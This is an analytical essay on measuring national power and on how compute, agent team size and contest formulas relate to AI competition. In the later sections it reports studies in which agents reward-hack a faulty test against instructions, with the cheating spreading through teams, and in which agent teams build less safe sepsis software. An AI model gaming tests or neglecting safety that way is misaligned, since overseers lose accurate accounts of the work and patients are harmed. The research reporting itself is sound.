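In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that the usual indices go wrong because they are gross measures, which add up a state's resources without subtracting what it costs to maintain and use them. A net measure subtracts three kinds of costs. Production costs include the raw materials an economy consumes and the pollution it causes. Welfare costs are what a country spends to keep its people fed and healthy, and security costs are what its government spends on policing and guarding its borders.

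These costs are heaviest for poor, populous states such as Russia before 1914, where peasants ate much of what they grew. GDP counts the whole harvest, and a state's CINC score rises with the number of peasants.

Nobody has good figures for these costs going back to 1816, so Beckley uses a proxy:

$$\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}=\frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

Output per person roughly indicates how much a country has left after covering its basic needs. If two states have the same GDP, the one with half as many people scores twice as high.

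The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes a more direct correction, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. Their "surplus domestic product" is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at bare subsistence. To compare the measures, suppose Arden has 80 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, industrial Brell has 20 million who each produce $3,000, and subsistence costs $700 a person.

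| Measure | Arden | Brell | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $80 billion | $60 billion | Arden, 1.3 to 1 |
| GDP minus subsistence | $24 billion | $46 billion | Brell, 1.9 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person (Arden = 1) | 1 | 2.25 | Brell, 2.3 to 1 |

Both net measures reverse the order. Beckley's proxy needs no estimate of subsistence, but it squares GDP, which magnifies any error in GDP. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, gives the example of Nigeria, whose measured GDP rose 89 percent overnight in 2014 when its statisticians updated their methods. The population had not changed, so Nigeria's score on Beckley's proxy would have risen 3.6-fold.

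### Rivalries that gross measures got wrong

Beckley's cases include Britain's long contest with China. For most of the nineteenth century China had a larger economy than Britain and a far larger army. Yet it lost the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, ceded Hong Kong and opened its ports to foreign trade on British terms. Most of China's output went to feeding its people, and its government needed much of its army to keep order at home.

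The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's GDP in 1870 was 1.9 times Britain's, but that the average person in Britain produced about six times as much. Beckley's proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, therefore puts Britain ahead by about 3 to 1. For 1820, however, Maddison's estimates put China ahead on the same proxy by about 2 to 1. Output per person may have been slow to reflect the advantage in ships and guns that Britain already had when the first war began.

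The United States had a higher GDP than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, but the Soviet Union, which made more steel and kept more men under arms, had the higher CINC score for most of the 1970s and 1980s. By Maddison's estimates for 1973, less than twenty years before the Soviet state collapsed, the Soviet economy was 43 percent the size of America's and its output per person 36 percent as high, so the United States led by more than 6 to 1 on Beckley's proxy. The Soviet Union also needed troops to hold down Eastern Europe, and the CINC counted those troops as strength.

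The CINC also ranks China first from 1999 to 2016, even though China's economy in 1999 was only about a ninth the size of America's at market exchange rates. China ranked first because of its population, number of soldiers and steel production. The index doesn't measure how well a state equips its soldiers or what its factories can make from the steel.

Clerical mistakes can also distort scores. The Correlates of War Project once entered Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, and correcting the number cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Revisions seldom change scores this much, and those in the project's third version correlated at 0.99 with those in the second. But the project warns that the quality of the figures varies greatly between states and years, and that quirks in each component make it hard to compare over time.

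### Beckley's test

Beckley tested the measures on 54 wars between two states and 276 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2010. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which a state threatens, displays or uses force without starting a full war. For each war or dispute, he checked whether the side with the higher score won.

| Measure | Wars predicted correctly | Disputes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
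| GDP | 68 percent | 64 percent |
| CINC | 70 percent | 64 percent |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78 percent | 70 percent |

Random guessing would predict half of the outcomes correctly. The CINC, which has six components and draws on decades of data collection, did almost exactly as well as GDP alone, and Beckley's proxy did better than both. Beckley also substituted his proxy for the measure used in recent studies from leading journals, which improved the fit of most of them.

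The evidence from wars is weaker than the percentages make it look. Seventy-eight percent of 54 is 42 wars and 70 percent is 38, so the proxy got only about four more wars right than the CINC did. If two equally good measures disagreed on only four wars, one or the other would get all four right one time in eight by luck. The proxy's advantage of about 16 disputes is harder to attribute to chance, although the 276 disputes are not independent tests, because many involve the same pairs of states. Beckley's argument about costs is another reason to believe the result, because it explains which states the gross measures should overrate, and China and the Soviet Union fit that pattern. The record of individual battles also supports the result, since the more economically developed side consistently outfought the poorer one in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987.

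### Barely better than guessing

The standard measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the two states' combined score. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) find that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end.

That doesn't necessarily contradict Beckley's 64 percent, because Beckley tested predictions of which side won, while Carroll and Kenkel try to predict the outcomes of disputes in general. Most disputes in the Correlates of War records end in stalemate, and knowing that one state is twice as strong as the other is little help in predicting whether a dispute will produce a winner.

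The way one scores a forecast also matters. Statisticians often use log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over all cases. Suppose a forecaster always gives the stronger side a 64 percent chance, and the stronger side wins 64 percent of the time. The average loss is

$$-(0.64\ln 0.64+0.36\ln 0.36)\approx 0.653$$

A forecaster who always says 50 percent has a log loss of 0.693. An index that picks 64 percent of winners, matching Beckley's result, reduces that loss by only 6 percent. If 60 percent of disputes end in stalemate and the index doesn't help predict which ones, the reduction falls to about 2 percent.

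| Share of winners picked | Reduction in log loss, no stalemates |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 |
| 64 percent | 6 percent |
| 70 percent | 12 percent |
| 78 percent | 24 percent |

The reduction quadruples between 64 and 78 percent, which helps in interpreting Carroll and Kenkel's other main result. They trained machine-learning models on the data behind the CINC to produce the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which is "an order of magnitude better" than the capability ratio at predicting dispute outcomes. This cannot mean that the score picks ten times as many winners, because the capability ratio already picks more than half.

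According to *The Balance of Power and War*, Carroll and Kenkel's learned score treats each of the CINC's components as a separate predictor in an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models. The score estimates the probability that one state would beat another if they fought. The CINC gives every component a fixed weight of one sixth, whereas an ensemble can weight steel heavily in some disputes and hardly at all in others, or count a large army as an advantage only for a state with the industry to supply it. The same components can predict outcomes far better when combined this way, so much of the CINC's weakness lies in how it combines them.

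Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 published analyses of pairs of states. The new scores usually improved the fit, including on cases that were not used to fit the models. Testing on such cases matters because a flexible model can fit the peculiarities of past disputes without predicting new ones well.

Beckley objects that the score cannot explain the outcomes it was fitted to. Mearsheimer saw the same circularity in defining power by results. The objection counts against using the score to explain why states win, but not against using it to forecast, since an insurer can predict accidents from a formula fitted to past accidents without knowing what causes them.

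This objection matters in practice for a compute index, because a learned index needs a long record of contests, and states have fought no wars in which inference compute was plainly the main difference between them. Anyone who sets the weight of compute today therefore has to use judgment. Kitchen considers the weights in most indices of national power essentially arbitrary, and says their designers often check the results only by asking whether the ranking looks right. When compute was added to the CINC as a seventh component, whether China or the United States ranked higher depended on a weight that no war had tested.

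### Counting weapons

Latent power takes time to become military power, so a count of actual weapons might better predict who wins wars. Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) measures the weapons each country held in every year from 1865 to 2019. In Souva's sample of wars between two states, the side with more military power by this measure won about 80 percent of the time.

| Measure, on Souva's sample | Wars predicted correctly |
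|---|---|
| GDP × GDP per person | 69 percent |
| Military spending | 75 percent |
| Weapons held | About 80 percent |

The measures predict better the closer they come to measuring what a state has built, rather than what it could build. Beckley's proxy estimates the wealth available for armed force. Military spending is the part of its wealth that a government chose to spend on armed force, and the weapons count covers what that money bought. We would expect this order if states often leave their latent power unused, as Britain did in the nineteenth century.

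In the table, Beckley's proxy correctly predicted the winners of 78 percent of the wars in his own set but only 69 percent of those in Souva's. That nine-point drop is larger than the eight points by which the proxy beat the CINC in Beckley's test. Because there are so few wars to test on, the choice of which to include can change a measure's success rate as much as a real improvement in the measure would.

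A state can spend less than its rival this year and still hold more weapons, because weapons last for years. Kitchen notes that a focus on current spending ignores stocks bought in the past. For example, one state might buy 40 units of equipment a year for 19 years and then 20 this year, while its rival buys 10 a year and then 30. If equipment lasts 20 years, the first state now holds 780 units and the rival 220. The rival outspends the first state by 3 to 2 this year but has less than a third as much equipment.

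Spending also measures military inputs rather than output. Cost overruns, corrupt contracts and veterans' pensions all raise a defense budget without adding usable weapons.

*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* found a similar order by another method. It compared the effects of military capabilities, wealth and democracy on the probability of winning a war. All three raised it, but relative capabilities had the largest effect, followed by wealth. States with greater capabilities also fought shorter wars. The study found that the often-reported tendency of democracies to win their wars depended on whether Israel was classed as Western, which is another case of one country swaying results in this field.

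A weapons count describes the start of a war better than its later years, because a long war gives the richer side time to build. In December 1941 a count of aircraft carriers would have made Japan look like a match for the United States in the Pacific, but over the next three years American shipyards built the United States a decisive lead.

### The fights that never happen

These success rates cover only contests that took place. A government that expects to lose badly usually gives way or avoids the quarrel, so the most one-sided contests tend to be missing from the record. This selection effect can make a good index look poor.

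Suppose 1,000 quarrels arise between states. In 600, one side is far stronger and would win a fight 95 percent of the time. In the other 400, the sides are close, and the stronger would win 60 percent of the time. If every quarrel led to a fight, an index that always identified the stronger side would predict the winner 81 percent of the time. Now suppose the weaker side gives way in nine out of ten of the lopsided quarrels. Only 60 of those then lead to a fight, along with all 400 of the close ones.

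| | Fights | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided quarrels | 60 | 57 |
| Close quarrels | 400 | 240 |
| All fights | 460 | 297 (65 percent) |

The index's success rate falls from 81 to 65 percent, about what Beckley found for the CINC in disputes, although the index is no worse than before. The stronger side also got its way in the 540 concessions, and if those are included, the index is right about 84 percent of the quarrels.

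There is some evidence that states behave this way. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzes pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and allows for distance, shared borders and whether either state was a major power. It estimates that a state with ten times its rival's CINC score has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state whose score equals its rival's. But pairs with a large gap in power are less likely to have a confrontation at all, regardless of who starts it. The chapter presents these results as a puzzle because they seem to support rival theories of war. Both results could hold if strong states start more of the fights and weak states avoid many of the hopeless ones.

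The same chapter, however, finds that the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of conflict, since most pairs of states have nothing to fight about in any given year. Carroll and Kenkel's work suggests considering power and grievance together. They re-ran a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues using DOE scores and found, contrary to the original, that conflict is always most likely when the state that gets the least from the existing arrangement is also much stronger than the other.

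Selection can distort the record in a more troubling way, because a weak state that does fight may know something the index leaves out, such as the quality of its troops, the help of an ally or how much its people are willing to endure. The lopsided fights that occur would then be the ones in which the index was most likely to be wrong. Kitchen observes that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, yet it failed to achieve its aims there. He concludes that power is best treated as a probability of prevailing. A single upset does not refute an index that gave the stronger side an 80 percent chance, but if the stronger side loses half of such fights, the index's probabilities are too high.

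### What success rate to expect from a compute index

A count of a state's compute is a gross measure of its latent power, so the most similar indices in these tests are GDP and the CINC, which predicted the winner in 64 to 70 percent of cases. Compute alone is unlikely to do better in a war between states today, because it leaves out soldiers, weapons and geography.

 

An analyst who used a rule that is right 70 percent of the time to predict the outcomes of five wars would have about a 17 percent chance of getting all five right. A net measure of inference compute might do better, as Beckley's proxy did. It would leave out compute that an owner needs for its customers or its own upkeep, and would allow for efficiency.

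An index of latent power might predict winners more often in experiments with AI agents than these rates suggest. Governments can avoid wars they expect to lose, so some lopsided contests never appear in the historical record. An experimenter can include such contests by pitting a large group of agents against a small one, whether or not the small one would choose to fight.

Souva's result suggests looking beyond chips to what their owners have already made with them. One example is a trained model. A developer that lost half its chips would still have the model, just as a state that halves its defense budget still has last year's tanks. Another is knowledge of an enemy's weaknesses. A state whose agents found a hundred flaws in a rival's power grid last year could exploit them today with very little compute, while a state with ten times as many chips might still be searching for its first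 flaw. An index of military power in AI would count tested models, agents already connected to the armed forces and flaws ready for use. Most of these are secret, so chips will remain much easier to count.

Any such index would also become outdated, as the CINC has by giving steel the same weight in 2012 as in 1880. The weights in a learned score can be fitted to past changes, but data from past wars can't show the value of a technology that nobody had yet used. The right weight for compute could rise as agents take on more military work, or fall if cheap models on ordinary hardware become good enough for most of that work.

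Kitchen adds that the kind of advantage that matters depends on the competition. In some competitions rank matters most, while in others it is the size of the gap or the distance from the best that anyone can do. The gap matters for translating intercepted messages, and the distance from the best matters for finding a flaw that only the best model can detect, so a single score cannot represent both.

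Governments that adopt an index may also start to pursue the score itself. During the Vietnam War, the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara used enemy body counts as a main measure of progress. Kitchen cites this as a case where measurement distorted both military behavior and strategy. A ministry judged by its total of H100 equivalents would have a reason to buy chips with high rated speeds, even when chips with faster memory would run more agents.

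## Whether more copies make a stronger group

A compute index assumes that more chips mean more copies, and that more copies make a stronger group. Experiments on the second assumption show that extra agents help a great deal when a task splits into independent parts, but can worsen results when each step depends on the one before.

### Two models of a growing group

Suppose N copies can share a fraction p of a task, while one copy has to do the rest alone. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain in speed:

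$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

If the copies can share 95 percent of the task, ten of them finish it 6.9 times as fast as one. But the other 5 percent still takes the same amount of time, so the group can never be more than 20 times as fast as one copy, even with 10,000 copies.

The other model is a power law, in which output grows as N^λ, just as discoveries might grow as a power of compute. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in copies gives ten times the output, but output has no upper limit.

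| Copies | Amdahl's law, 95 percent shared | Power law, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 |

Under the power law, a tenfold lead in copies gives the same proportional advantage whatever the size of the groups. Under Amdahl's law, 100 copies are 2.4 times as strong as 10, but 10,000 are less than 2 percent stronger than 1,000. An index built on shares of the world total, like the CINC, preserves only the ratio between two actors, so it is suitable under a power law but misleading under Amdahl's law.

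Even if output follows a power law in compute, a group's lead in compute may overstate its lead in output. With an exponent λ of 0.5, the American lead over China of about 7 to 1 in compute would be about 2.6 to 1 in output. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would fall from 1.5 to 1 in compute to 1.2 to 1 in output.

Both models describe a group working on one task. When the work consists of many separate tasks, such as translating documents, output rises almost in proportion to the number of copies. Diminishing returns matter more when a contest depends on one hard problem, such as a proof or the design of a weapon.

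### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. The work took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took up a line of research it had learned about from his work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American.

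The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they must have worked apart most of the time. OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the other groups.

The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost $6.5 million, though OpenAI ran a stronger internal model whose costs are unknown. Many companies and most governments could afford that sum if someone sold them access to such a model.

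It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 hours of agent time. The Navier–Stokes agents used up to 880,000 hours, but the Euler problem was meant to be easier, and they started with its solution. OpenAI also switched them to a further-trained model partway through, so better copies may have mattered more than additional ones.

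To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to run the same model from the same starting point with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, several times each. If each of n agents, working independently, has a small chance p of finding the proof in 88 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Agents | One agent's chance is 1 in 1,000 | One agent's chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 63 percent |
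| 1,000 | 63 percent | Over 99.99 percent |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99 percent | Almost certain |

In the first case, an actor with only 100 agents would probably have failed. In the second, the last 9,000 agents added almost nothing. A single success with 10,000 agents is equally likely in both cases.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes raises the same difficulty. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours on a database of DNA and found an enzyme system with repeats like those of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The system's function is still unknown. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes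 the same finding. He also suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

The agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. This kind of search is easy to divide because agents can examine different enzymes without waiting for each other. If it divided perfectly, 95 agents would have needed 210 hours. The extra agents probably saved time, but without a smaller run nobody can say whether 95 agents would also have spotted the pattern in 21 hours. People then had to read the reports and run the laboratory tests. More agents do little to shorten that stage, which corresponds to the undivided part of the task in Amdahl's law.

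### Dividing a fixed budget

Controlled studies use far smaller groups, but they can compare a team with a single agent on the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same instructions, tools and total compute. Some teams worked under a coordinating agent, some debated as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and then pooled their answers.

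| Task | Best team against a single agent | Worst team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81 percent | +57 percent |
| Finding information on the web | +9 percent | −35 percent |
| Office work with many tools | +6 percent | −11 percent |
| Running a computer from the command line | +2 percent | −19 percent |
| Fixing software | −2 percent | −15 percent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39 percent | −70 percent |

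On average across all tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Teams helped most in financial analysis, where coordinated teams succeeded 63 percent of the time and single agents 35 percent, because the work splits naturally. One agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third examines its operations.

In the Minecraft task, an agent has to make an object from a recipe. A single agent looks up the recipe, puts the materials in place and makes the object. One coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object. Only the third job was necessary, but the team spent much of its budget on messages about the other two.

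These losses would not necessarily hurt an actor with more chips. Kim and colleagues held total compute constant, so each agent in a team had less compute than an agent working alone. An actor with ten times its rival's compute could run one agent at full strength on the Minecraft task and use the remaining chips elsewhere. The experiment shows that extra copies may be useless to such an actor on a sequential task, but it doesn't show that having them is a disadvantage.

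Coordination is expensive even where it does no harm. Averaged over the six tasks, single agents took 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response, and succeeded 46.6 percent of the time. Coordinated teams took 27.7 turns and succeeded 46.3 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns for teams of *n* agents:

$$\text{turns}=2.72\times(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this formula, doubling a team roughly triples the turns it needs, and a team of ten would need about 157 turns. But the formula comes from very small teams that communicated often. The coordinated teams sent a message about every 440 tokens, roughly a hundred times as often as OpenAI's agents. A large group that communicates as rarely as those agents may avoid most of the extra turns.

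When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five when a coordinator was in charge. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar range for agents that build web applications, with tokens used per agent lowest at about eight agents and rising in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team could still be worthwhile for an owner with compute to spare.

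The title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded at a task more than about 45 percent of the time. This was the most robust of Kim and colleagues' statistical results, though they tested models from 2025 and earlier. If it holds for newer models, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve. Owners may then use large groups mainly for problems that no single agent can solve, as OpenAI did.

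### Waiting, deferring and copying

A group of agents sometimes achieves less than a single agent would. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent with a list of jobs to run. The agents shared a token budget too small to run all the jobs, so they had to agree on which mattered most. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. When the agents couldn't message each other, they achieved only 7 percent.

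Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that number rose from 3.3 to 4 as the team quadrupled. The jobs and budgets also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

Better organization recovered much of the loss. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' scores at every size. In another test, 17 to 52 agents each served one patient at a fully booked clinic. A few firm instructions, such as not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. A single agent that handled every patient without those instructions reached 84.3 percent. But Paliskara and colleagues' agents served users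 with competing wishes, so the results apply more directly to many small actors than to a workforce under one owner.

Agents with a common goal can also act less safely as a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one manager agent and eight coders to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

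Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each coder wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data or to repair a failure they had noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

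Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was giving one coder authority over the safety of the whole program and having the manager write a safety document for everyone. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference between teams and single agents. The size of the loss therefore can't be predicted from the model or the number of agents alone.

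These teams' programs were less safe but also saved money, so the lower safety does not necessarily mean the teams were weaker. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier research by Shen and colleagues in which teams in simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents but less aligned, meaning they followed people's aims and rules less closely. An owner who adds agents might get more output but have less control over it.

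Cheating can also spread through a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, as 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

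Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Counting the programs that passed their tests would overestimate how much such a network had achieved.

The outcome depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second one. It also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. An owner may therefore be able to avoid this drawback by choosing a different model, without reducing the number of copies.

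### Copies that make the same mistakes

Idle agents, extra messages and invalid work consume resources that the group could otherwise use, so they resemble the costs that Beckley subtracts from a large population. But copies of a model start out identical and tend to make the same choice when given the same information, whereas people differ in their training and experience, so one person often catches another's mistake.

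*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents running the same model had to choose between resources. The group could complete up to eight jobs if the agents spread out well. Some groups' instructions contained no number, some gave all nine agents the same number, and some gave each agent a different number.

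| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Across all groups, agents requested the most popular resource about equally often whether their numbers matched or differed. Groups with different numbers did better because the numbers led the nine agents in each group to make different choices, whereas a shared number influenced them all in the same way. Giving agents different numbers requires almost nothing extra, but it did not help Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource in every condition.

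Shared mistakes are more serious when a group has to judge something that nobody can check. Suppose that many copies estimate the size of an enemy's arsenal, and that the correlation between the errors of any two copies is ρ. The average of N estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If the copies' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 copies' estimates is about as accurate as averaging 9 independent ones, and 10,000 copies raise that number only to about 10. An actor with a hundred times its rival's compute, running 10,000 copies to the rival's 100, would therefore gain almost no accuracy from the extra copies.

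Copies of a model do not share every mistake, because chance affects what each one writes and they may see different information. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents. Teams that pooled their answers without checking made slightly more errors than single agents.

Shared errors also matter less when a wrong answer is easy to recognize. A computer can check a formal proof, so a group needs only one correct attempt, and the failed attempts waste only compute. The group can still fail if every copy overlooks the same idea. OpenAI used different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches, which may have reduced that risk, much as the different numbers did for groups of nine.

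Mixing different models is another way to vary the mistakes, but it has not worked well so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on finding information on the web. Those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals gained 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to their stronger members.

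## Who wins when AI systems with unequal compute compete

A group that gets more done than another may still lose to it, because in a contest the result depends on what both sides do. Economists describe contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a probability of winning. In its most common version, the ratio form, the probability depends on the ratio between the two sides' resources:

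$$P(A\ \text{wins})=\frac{C_A^{\,s}}{C_A^{\,s}+C_B^{\,s}}$$

Here C_A and C_B are the two sides' compute, and *s* sets how strongly a compute lead affects the chance of winning. Compute makes no difference if *s* is 0, and the side with more compute almost always wins if *s* is very large.

| *s* | Chance of winning with twice the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 percent | 76 percent |
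| 1 | 67 percent | 91 percent |
| 2 | 80 percent | 99 percent |

When *s* is 1, A's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined compute. Scholars of war calculate the capability ratio as a share in the same way. If the United States and China each used all their compute in a contest, the United States, with about 7 times as much, would win 73 percent of the time when *s* is 0.5, 88 percent when it is 1, and 98 percent when it is 2.

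The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two sides' resources matters instead of the ratio:

$$P(A\ \text{wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(C_B-C_A)}}$$

In the difference form with *k* = 0.1, a side with 20 units has a 73 percent chance of beating one with 10, and a side with 110 units has the same chance against one with 100. The ratio form with *s* = 1 gives 67 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights on uniform ground with full information, and he preferred the difference form where the loser has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired.

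The difference form also explains why some states give in without a fight, because a side that commits nothing still keeps a small share of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize four times as much as the other and commits 66 units. The other commits nothing and keeps 7 percent. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, so both sides always commit something.

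Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that economists can derive the ratio form from four different kinds of theory. But to find *s* for AI systems, we need to see them compete.

### Hex and other board games

The clearest early evidence comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search program looks ahead from them. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and ran about 700 million matches between them.

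Jones measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) shows that dividing this slope by 400 gives *s*, so *s* is about 1.25 here. A player with twice the training compute would then win 70 percent of games, and one with ten times as much would win 95 percent. Jones says that a player with twice the compute wins roughly two thirds of games, which corresponds to *s* = 1.

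These figures are for training compute, because every player in those matches did the same amount of search before each move. Jones also varied the search on the 9×9 board and found that a player with ten times the training compute could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the playing compute. A tenfold increase in playing compute therefore adds about 425 Elo points, so *s* for inference is about 1.06, and a player with twice its opponent's playing compute wins 68 percent of games. By the same ratio, ten times the playing compute has the same effect as about seven times the training compute, which is within the three- to tenfold range that Ord cites for language models.

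Jones compares the two-thirds result to a lottery. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with 200 draws beats one with 100 draws two thirds of the time, because each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. A group of copies that try a problem separately and submit their best attempt competes in much the same way.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) extends this idea to language models. It proves that if an agent solves a problem several times independently and keeps the best attempt, its Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the ratio form implies. The paper also tests agents that revise their work over one long session, during which software condenses their earlier work to make room for more. After the first few times this happens, an agent improves no faster than it would by making independent attempts.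 The paper presents this as evidence that people are still better than agents at learning as they work.

The value of *s* varies between games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces, and found an *s* of about 0.55 for training compute in both. A player with twice its opponent's training compute would win only 59 percent of the points, and one with ten times as much would win 78 percent. They could not explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that the type of game or the design of the networks might be responsible.

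A compute lead also stops helping once both players are close to perfect. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and column. A player with too little compute does no better than random play, and doubling a very small amount may change nothing. These values of *s* hold only between these two limits.

### Chess engines and draws

A game of Hex always has a winner, whereas strong chess programs usually draw. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the chess program Komodo play 3,000-game matches against a copy of itself that had half as much time.

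| Starting time for each side | Faster copy's opponent wins | Draws | Faster copy wins | Implied *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds against 10 | 45 percent | 49 percent | 6 percent | 1.20 |
| 160 seconds against 80 | 33 percent | 63 percent | 4 percent | 0.84 |
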